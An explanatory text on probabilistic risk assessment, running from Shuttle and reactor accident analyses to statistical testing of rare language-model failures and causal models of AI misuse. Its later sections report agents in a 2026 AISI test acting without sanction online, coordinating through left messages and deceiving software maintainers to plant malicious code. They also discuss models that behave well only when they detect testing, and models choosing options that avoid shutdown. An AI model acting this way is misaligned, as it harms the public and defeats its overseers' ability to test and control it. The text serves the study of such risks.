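After the accident, NASA re-examined the whole Shuttle under stricter rules, and the number of top-ranked items rose to 4,686. The number in the main engines' pumps and turbines rose from 8 to 67. The National Research Council warned that giving thousands of items equal attention would distract senior managers from the most likely dangers. It recommended that NASA rank the items immediately and, when deciding on waivers, consider how probable each failure was and how probable its worst effect was. It also wanted NASA to adopt probabilistic risk assessment,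 in which analysts break an accident into a chain of events, assign each event a probability and combine the probabilities.

The committee expected the answers to be imprecise. It suggested that analysts combine test data, flight records and engineering judgement into a curve showing how plausible each failure rate was. If the whole curve lay in the safe range, NASA could fly despite the uncertainty. If most of it lay in the unsafe range, engineers had to change the design or the procedures. If the curve covered both ranges, engineers needed more tests, because asking the same experts again would add no information.

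### The estimates NASA did have

NASA's managers used an estimate of the probability of losing a Shuttle, but they had little evidence for it. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could expect to lose one Shuttle in almost 300 years of daily launches.

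The safety officer for the launch range had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that the count covered uncrewed rockets. For a crewed vehicle, they argued, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

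Feynman made a similar estimate for the main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three of those failures came in the second half, so engineers were clearly fixing faults. He guessed that at least one more unexpected failure would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, which makes the risk about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Such estimates are rough, but other people can check the reasoning.

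Officials also treated earlier successes as evidence of safety. When they found that gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius, they claimed a "safety factor of three", because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman replied that the design allowed for no erosion at all, so any erosion was a warning. The 24 flights before Challenger could not show which estimate of the risk was right, because NASA had a 79 per cent chance of completing them without a loss if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and was almost certain to do so if it was 1 in 100,000.

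NASA later used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk of earlier shuttle flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces NASA's result of 1 in 12 for the first flight. One earlier assessment had put the risk at 1 in 35, and another had put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A news report on collectSPACE, a space-history site, gives slightly different retrospective figures: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, NASA had only a 7 per cent chance of reaching its 25th flight without a loss, so either it was lucky or the retrospective figures are too high.

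The new model also included software. Orr (2015), who analysed dangerous errors in the Shuttle's flight programs, reports that NASA put the risk of a fatal software failure during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight, which would be 2 per cent of the total risk. The Department of Defense maintains that nobody can base such a figure on historical data, but a rough estimate was enough to suggest that software was not the Shuttle's main danger.

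Successful flights alone did little to make the Space Shuttle safer. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main causes of that risk. It fell markedly only after accidents exposed those causes, and it fell almost tenfold over the life of the programme.

Probabilistic methods did not prevent a second Shuttle disaster. NASA developed and used these methods extensively after Challenger, according to Safie and Fuller, two of its engineers. Yet in 2003 Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, again killing seven people, because insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch. To comply with a government directive, NASA had stopped using Freon to apply the foam. Benjamin and colleagues report that this change unexpectedly increased the number of debris strikes and raised the total risk by about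 80 per cent.

They also estimate that the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have shown just before Challenger's last flight, and about three times by the 87th flight. These errors are large, but much smaller than management's, whose figure was too low by a factor of 10,000 if the true risk before Challenger was 1 in 10.

### Fault trees and event trees

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US government, was the first modern probabilistic risk assessment to cover a whole system in detail. It used event trees, diagrams that start with something going wrong and trace the sequences of events that could follow. It combined these with fault trees, which start with a failure and work backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

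Suppose a reactor loses grid power once every ten years. Its cooling pumps then depend on two diesel generators. If neither starts, operators have a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and they succeed nine times in ten. These invented figures give the following event tree.

| Generators | Power restored in time? | Result | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one starts | Not needed | Core safe | 0.09986 |
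| Neither starts | Yes | Core safe | 0.000126 |
| Neither starts | No | Core damaged | 0.000014 |

The analyst uses a fault tree to estimate the chance that neither generator starts. If each fails independently one time in 50, both fail one time in 2,500, a probability of 0.0004. But both draw fuel from one tank, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that contaminated fuel stops them together. Either cause is enough, so the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets about 0.0014. The resulting estimate is that the core is damaged about once in 71,000 reactor-years.

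The shared tank accounts for about 70 per cent of that risk, so giving each generator its own tank would remove far more risk than adding a third generator to the same tank. This would be true even if the plant lost grid power twice as often as the analyst assumed, although the total risk would double.

The calculation goes wrong if the analyst misses a cause. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid, and then a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Suppose a flood that disables both the grid and the generators strikes the invented plant once in 10,000 years, and operators restore power in time in only half of those cases. That adds a 1-in-20,000 yearly risk of core damage, more than three times the risk from everything else in the tree combined.

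### From the Reactor Safety Study to Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study put the risk of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed its method of analysing accidents, but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The reviewers could not say whether the calculated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

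Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Safety rules had focused on the sudden break of a very large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study had found that smaller leaks, equipment faults and human errors contributed more to the risk, and the accident involved all three.

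The study had correctly identified a neglected type of accident but missed an important reason why one would escalate. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the melting mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room, a factor the study had left out when it calculated how likely emergency cooling was to fail.

Official inquiries into the accident encouraged wider use of probabilistic analysis, and the US regulator gradually adopted it. In 1986 it set safety goals, including that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. In 1995 it decided to use probabilistic assessment in all its regulatory work, as far as methods and data allowed, while keeping its fixed design rules. A reactor must still withstand specified accidents and have several layers of protection, even if its owner calculates that those accidents are very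 unlikely. Touzet and colleagues found a similar combination of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five industries they examined.

### What two or three accidents can show

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The last column of the table shows how likely a record at least that bad would be if the estimate were right and the risk never changed.

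| Estimate | Observed rate | Chance of at least that many accidents |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers: 1 in 100,000 per flight | 1 in 68 | About 1 in a million |
| NASA engineers: 1 in 100 per flight | 1 in 68 | 39 per cent |
| Reactor Safety Study: 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year | 1 in 5,000 | 4 per cent |

Feynman collected the NASA estimates after the Challenger accident, which may have made the engineers more pessimistic, so counting only the 110 later flights gives a fairer test. The managers' figure still does very badly, because one of those flights was lost and their figure implied only about a 1-in-900 chance of any loss.

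The reactor record is harder to interpret. Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year, so the study's estimate may have been nearly right or more than ten times too low. But if the true rate had been one in a million, the chance of three accidents would have been less than one in a million. A few events can therefore show that an estimate was extremely optimistic, but not which of the more cautious estimates is best.

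The result also depends on what one counts. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives a rate closer to 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that the American study did not cover. Later assessments of US plants mostly put core damage at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and no US core has melted since Three Mile Island. But that record is weak evidence too, because even at the higher rate one would expect only about 0.4 melts in the roughly 4,000 reactor-years since then.

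Benjamin and colleagues argue that only Fukushima arose from a risk that analysts already knew about. One accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000, so on their reading the study estimated the known risks well but missed others. This test favours the study, because they decided which accidents came from known risks after the accidents had happened, and they acknowledge that some people would say analysts had underestimated the danger at Fukushima as well.

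They suggest adding a safety margin for risks that analysts have missed or underrated. For early reactors, they estimate that the total risk was 4 to 10 times the calculated figure. Comparing early and later failure rates gives a factor of about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets and 3 for the American Atlas. The Delta rocket needed almost no margin because its builders had replaced the parts that had proved unreliable in its predecessor, Thor.

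An estimate that is ten times too low can still be good enough for some decisions. The hospital's second check on its agent's orders is worth buying if the yearly chance of the $50 million failure is above 0.4 per cent. If analysts estimate that chance at 0.02 per cent, multiplying it by ten to allow for error gives only 0.2 per cent, and the hospital can decline the check. If they estimate it at 0.1 per cent, the same margin gives 1 per cent, and the hospital should buy the check.

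### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A tenfold margin may be far too small when the calculated probability is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if its argument is sound. The full probability also includes the case in which the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

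Here *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The second term is then one in a million. This makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

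A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with flaws is probably higher. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important or somebody miscalculates. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 after one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

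The formula matters most for the strictest safety limits. Suppose the hospital's analysts calculate a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing more than $50 million, well within its limit of 1 in 10,000. If there is a 5 per cent chance that they have missed something important, and the chance of the loss would then be 1 per cent, the total is about 1 in 2,000, or five times the limit. The same correction would barely change a calculated risk of 10 per cent.

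If a risk is estimated at one in a billion, an error could mean that the true risk is far higher, but it can't be lower by more than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for ordinary probabilities, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the probability of disaster if the argument fails. In the one-in-a-billion example, raising that probability to 1 in 10 makes the total about 1 in 10,000, and lowering it to one in a million makes it two in a billion. The formula therefore shows that the report's figure is unreliable but cannot be used to calculate a reliable one.

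Analysts can reduce the problem by finding a second, independent argument. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the example falls to about two in a billion. But two arguments that rely on the same theory can both fail if that theory is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses how courts should treat hazardous experiments, cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no one could show that the chance of a mistake was anywhere near that small.

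### What the method contributed, and where AI differs

Probabilistic assessment has been better at finding weak points than at calculating total risk. The National Research Council reported that an assessment of a modern nuclear plant typically identifies several million sequences that could melt the core. Only 20 to 50 of them contribute much to the risk, and five to ten account for 90 per cent of it. Engineers can study those few exhaustively. NASA's managers had no comparable ranking of their 2,369 items.

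These rankings depend on knowing how the system's parts work and how often they fail. Engineers at a plant can start a diesel generator hundreds of times and count the failures, and they have drawings that show which pumps it supplies. A trained AI model has no equivalent set of parts, so an analyst can put "the agent orders a fatal dose" in a fault tree but can't break it down into failures of components that have been tested separately.

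Benjamin and colleagues found that the risk of losing a launch vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each unexpected cause as soon as it appeared. That worked because most of the vehicle stayed the same from one flight to the next. A developer that replaces its model every few months may remove old faults and introduce new ones, so a year without accidents is weaker evidence that the next version is safe. Agents also face attackers who deliberately look for ways to make them fail, whereas no one was choosing the weather to damage an O-ring.

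The comparison works better for the equipment and people around the model. The hospital can draw a tree that includes the pharmacist's check, the nurse's check and the limits on the agent's access, and measure how often each one fails. It can also look for shared causes of failure, such as a faulty update that reaches every copy of the agent at once. For the model itself, the hospital would have to rely mainly on how often the whole system fails in tests.

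## What testing can show about rare failures of AI models

The hospital's staff can measure how often common mistakes happen by counting them in tests. The rarer a failure is, the more likely a test is to end without one, and staff then have to work out how much they can conclude from seeing none.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually take as their upper limit the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent:

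(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model's true failure rate were above 3/*n*, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing *n* test runs without a failure. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 1,000. To support a claim of at most one failure in ten million, a developer needs about 30 million runs with no failures, or about 47 million with one. A model that fails once in ten million queries would still fail about 100 times in a billion.

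The true rate may also be far below the limit. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that a sample with no failures cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. For a model that answers a billion queries a day, the first means a failure every ten days and the second one every 270 million years.

A hospital that accepts at most one fatal dosing error in a million orders would need three million orders without one to show that the agent meets this limit, which would take about four years at 2,000 orders a day. The $50 million failure has a break-even probability of 0.4 per cent a year, and showing that its actual probability is lower would take 750 hospital-years without such a failure. A group of 500 hospitals could collect that record in 18 months if their failures were independent and nobody changed the agent during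 that time.

### The 1993 arguments about software

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not establish the very low failure rates that safety-critical software needs. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA. A computer that just met the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before it failed. Even with 10,000 computers running at once, testers would need 34 years without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was no higher than the target.

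Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. The first is to record how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate the trend, but reaching such low rates this way would still take far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions rarely fail together. But in experiments, such versions had failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often they fail together takes as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

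In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has roughly an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Anyone who claims it is much more reliable than that must already have strong grounds for trusting it. They considered several, including a good development process, experience with similar programs and mathematical proof, and thought none strong enough to support a claim of ultrahigh dependability.

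These arguments apply to testers who see only whether each run succeeded. They are weaker if engineers can prove that a safeguard works for every input, which may be possible for a short program that rejects excessive doses. They are also weaker if each run provides more information than a pass or a fail. For example, a language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or symbol) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token before one is chosen. A tester who can see these probabilities can tell that a dangerous token had a one-in-a-million chance even though the model did not produce it.

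### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Importance sampling uses this extra information to estimate a model's failure rate from tests on a copy altered to fail more often. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, and the altered copy gives one once in ten. In 1,000 attempts, the copy gives about 100 dangerous answers. In this example, the original was 100,000 times less likely to give each of them, so testers count each as 1/100,000 of an answer. The total is about 0.001, and dividing it by the 1,000 attempts gives the original rate of about one in a million.

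Wu and Hilton tested this idea on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens in eight styles, including Python code and Spanish text, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's first choice to come next. For each model and style, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times. They compared the estimates with the rates they had measured in about 4.3 billion runs. A one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times in that many runs, so the measured rates for the rarest tokens are rough.

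Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the token more likely. Two others extrapolated from the model's internal activity without searching for such inputs. The better of these two splits each record of internal activity into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the token. The method assumes the two parts vary independently.

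Importance sampling was more accurate than either form of extrapolation, the simpler of which was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Wu and Hilton's error score penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, so an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Wu and Hilton still see promise in using the model's internal activity, because it might work when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure.

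Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in that comparison. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. The error score does not work with zeros, so Wu and Hilton had first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu devised a score that works with zeros, and a method that breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, if each of six steps has a 1-in-10 chance given the one before, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance.

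When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's better extrapolation method could do best because it tends to overestimate. A hospital mainly worried about missing a danger might reasonably prefer that bias.

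### Rare answers from larger models

Wu and Hilton acknowledged that single tokens and random inputs are unrealistic. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers from five openly available chat models. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around its safety training. An automated judge rated Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, the judge rated at least one answer harmful for 74 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

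These results depend on the judge's accuracy, which has to be higher for rarer failures. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer at least once, even if the model were perfectly safe.

Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling. They adjusted each model's internal activity to make it more likely to answer harmful requests, then reweighted the results to estimate how often the original model would do so. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

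In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure such a probability to within 10 per cent. They instead retrained a copy of the model to make the event more common, while keeping the copy close to the original. They tested this method on more than 300 events, using GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion.

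For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the retraining. With the retrained GPT-2, 128 samples were enough to put 95 per cent of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. Such estimates are imprecise but may be enough for a decision. If a developer's limit is one in ten million and its estimate is one in a billion, the model would still be within the limit even if the estimate were 16 times too low.

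Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the output. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could calculate the true probability another way. They note that Angell and colleagues' reference figures for harmful answers go no lower than 1 in 10,000, so there is much less evidence about how accurate such methods are for realistic harms with a probability of 1 in a billion.

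The altered copy may also miss some ways of failing. Suppose the hospital's agent can reach a fatal dose by misreading a unit or by confusing two patients, and the altered copy almost always misreads the unit. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the samples may give no sign of it. Yang and colleagues accept that they cannot use the observed results to certify that they have covered unobserved failures.

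*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't alter the model. It pauses the model partway through many answers, copies those that seem to be heading towards the failure and drops some of the others. Suppose 2 of 100 partial answers look dangerous. The method might replace them with 50 copies that share their 2 per cent of the probability, and keep 50 of the other 98 to represent the remaining 98 per cent. A poor guess about which answers look dangerous makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Researchers can also reuse the samples if they later change their definition of the failure. But a single set of samples can miss a rare failure completely.

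### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Most methods for estimating rare answers deal with a fixed query or a defined set of random inputs. A deployed model receives many different queries, and a few of them may account for most of the danger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how bad the worst query will be when a model receives far more queries than its developer tested. Most of the research team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they studied.

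They first measure each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the level that only one query in *n* exceeds, they assume that, for large *n*:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*⁻ᵏ

They estimate the constants *c* and *k* from the ten highest results in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. For one query in 100,000 it is about 1.8, a probability of about 1 in 60. A developer whose worst test query had a probability of 1 in 10,000 would therefore expect a much more dangerous query after release.

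The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and tested them on two Claude models, each before and after safety training. In most of the tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without repeated sampling. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query would elicit the harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

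These forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test results instead of the worst ten, missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Their method underestimated the true value 34 per cent of the time, while the simpler one did so 72 per cent of the time.

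A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled answers repeatedly to check for useful instructions in any wording, counting an answer as a success if it contained a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Another experiment tested whether instructions that gave a model a particular job, such as health assistant, would lead it to choose options that increased its own power or kept it from being shut down. Those forecasts were also fairly accurate, with an average error of 5 percentage points, but the questions were multiple choice and the model might act differently in real work.

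Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 and assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same source. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would require a factor of a million, and nobody can check such a forecast before release. Angell and colleagues have since combined this approach with importance sampling, which lets forecasts start from the estimated probability of any harmful answer rather than that of one chosen sentence. They report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on queries they had not tested.

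### The UK tests of July 2026

Agents that work for hours can fail in ways that a single answer doesn't reveal. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 4.5 to 14.4 per cent.

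The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs gave only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval would be about 3 to 23 per cent.

The 8.2 per cent rate is also an average across very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs, but each had only about nine runs. A model that took unsanctioned action in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8 per cent chance of taking none in nine. With more runs of Mythos 5 and fewer of the others, AISI would have reported a higher overall rate for the same behaviour.

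AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, staff had also set up the task wrongly, so that it appeared impossible without going beyond the instructions. But agents misbehaved in runs with the correct instructions too. None of these conditions applies when someone asks a public version of a model to summarise a report, so the 8.2 per cent figure does not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

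Counting runs also treats minor and serious misconduct alike. The actions ranged from leaving messages for other agents to a sustained attempt to get malicious code into publicly used software by deceiving its maintainers. AISI found no real-world harm. By the 3/*n* rule, 122 harmless runs can exclude only a rate of harm above about 2.5 per cent, even under the same conditions. AISI adds that several attempts nearly succeeded and that alert people stopped them, so the result might have been different with a slightly different group of bystanders.

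The tests show that this kind of behaviour is possible, which was new information. A hospital deciding whether to give an agent open internet access could reasonably act on that finding without an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.

### Why test results may not carry over to use

These calculations hold only if the tests resemble the agent's later use. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of advanced systems depend on their context, instructions and tools, and a hospital may change all three within a month of buying an agent. Suppose a developer completes 30 million test runs without a failure but leaves out a kind of order that makes up 1 per cent of real use, and the agent fails on one in 1,000 of those orders. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, 100 times the limit the developer thought it had established.

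Attackers make the gap larger because they choose their inputs. Suppose one wording in 100,000 produces a harmful answer half the time, and other wordings never do. People who pick wordings at random will get a harmful answer once in 200,000 attempts on average, but someone who knows the right wording will get one about half the time and can share that wording with others. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's responses. For such attackers, the effort needed to find a successful attack is more informative than an average failure rate.

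A model might also behave well only when it detects signs of training or testing, a possibility that Wu and Hilton discuss. Clean tests are no evidence against this, because such a model would pass them too. If a developer starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that its model is like this, 30 million clean runs should leave the suspicion at 1 per cent or slightly higher, because they make only ordinary faults less likely. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophic output over a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model could encounter in use. Testers would need a method that can detect a tiny probability without waiting for the failure to happen.

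AISI's tests may also overstate how readily the agents would deceive people they knew to be real, if the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. AISI could not establish how far they believed this.

Testing copies of a model one at a time also doesn't show whether their shared defects will make them fail together. To find out, testers have to create a shared fault, such as an error in a common data source, and run many copies at once. They also need to let the copies interact, as AISI's agents did without anyone planning it.

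An update can introduce new faults, so a developer that releases a new version every three months would need 120 million clean runs a year to show the same one-in-ten-million limit for each version by plain sampling. It could do fewer with good evidence that an update had not changed the relevant behaviour.

### Which failures testing can count

| Failure | What tests can establish |
|---|---|
| Wrong doses on ordinary orders | A failure rate, or an upper limit of about 3/*n* if none occur |
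| A harmful answer to a known request | An estimate for much rarer failures than plain sampling can measure, often with an error of a factor of ten or more, if testers have access to the model's internals |
| The worst answer to many similar requests | A forecast for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as in the test |
| Unsanctioned action by an agent during a long task | A rate for the tested model and conditions, usually with a wide interval because long runs are costly |
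| Harm from a determined attacker | That an attack exists and how much effort it took to find, but no rate of attacks per year |
| Misbehaviour that a model hides during tests | No rate from counting passes and failures |
| Many copies failing together | Whether a particular shared fault causes it, but not how often that fault will arise |

The hospital can itself count the failures in the first row, and its supplier may be able to estimate those in the next three. For attackers, hidden misbehaviour and simultaneous failures, it is more useful for the hospital to test the safeguards around the agent. If staff plant 3,000 excessive doses among the agent's orders and the dose-limiting program blocks every one, the program probably misses no more than 1 in 1,000 doses of that kind. That result holds whether the agent made a mistake or an intruder was controlling it, provided the intruder cannot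 change the program or find a kind of dose that staff did not plant. To estimate how often such an intruder will appear, the hospital would still need records of past attacks or specialists' judgement.

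## Causal models and expert estimates of AI catastrophe

Specialists can help the hospital estimate the danger from intruders in two ways. They can estimate the chance of each step that leads to harm, so that an analyst can combine the estimates in a causal model. Or they can estimate the chance of the whole event directly, as people do in surveys and forecasting tournaments.

### Building a causal model

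*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for estimating how much extra harm people could do with an AI model's help. The team, which includes Touzet, works at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management.

| Step | What analysts do | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combine types of attacker, target and attack, and keep a representative few | None needed yet |
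| 2. Break each one down | Separate the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and loss per success | None needed yet |
| 3. Set a baseline | Estimate each factor without AI | Incident records, case studies and expert review |
| 4. Choose indicators | Match each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI models | Published test results |
| 5. Estimate the effect of AI | Ask how each factor would change if a model could do tasks up to a given difficulty | Expert judgement |
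| 6. Combine | Draw values from the experts' ranges many times and multiply them | Calculation |

The final step uses a simple product:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 firms a year, 5 per cent of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI increases the number of groups by a fifth, the attacks per group by half and the loss per success by a quarter, and raises the success rate to 8 per cent. The expected loss rises to $72 million a year, 3.6 times as much, although no single factor has doubled.

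The chance of success is usually also a product of several probabilities, because an attacker has to complete several steps. Small steps are easier to estimate, and estimating them separately shows which safeguard matters most. But each split requires analysts to specify particular routes to the harm and leave out others. An expert who judges the outcome as a whole may allow for those other routes without listing them.

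In the fifth step, experts answer questions of the form "if this is the hardest task an AI model can reliably do, how likely is this part of the attack to succeed?" They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and can revise them privately.

### From a benchmark score to a loss

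*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of its models covers ransomware attacks by moderately skilled criminals on small and medium-sized firms.

This model uses two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 tasks based on real software flaws. To represent the best AI of October 2025, the researchers used scores of 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark, and nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the model's factors at each level. The model has ten factors, so each specialist provided up to 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons.

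A benchmark score corresponds to a level of difficulty, and the specialists' estimates for that level replace their estimates for the case without AI. A computer combines the estimates by repeatedly choosing one specialist at random, drawing a value for each factor from that person's ranges and multiplying the values. Because each round uses only one person's answers, a specialist who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high results, which would mostly disappear if the computer mixed different people's answers.

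The specialists' answers implied that AI raises expected losses from this kind of attack, and raises them further once it can do every task in both benchmarks. But the average increase was above the middle half of the results, so a minority of very high values had pulled it up. If eight specialists expected losses to double and a ninth expected them to grow a hundredfold, the average would be a 13-fold increase. An organisation using that average would need to find out why the ninth specialist disagreed.

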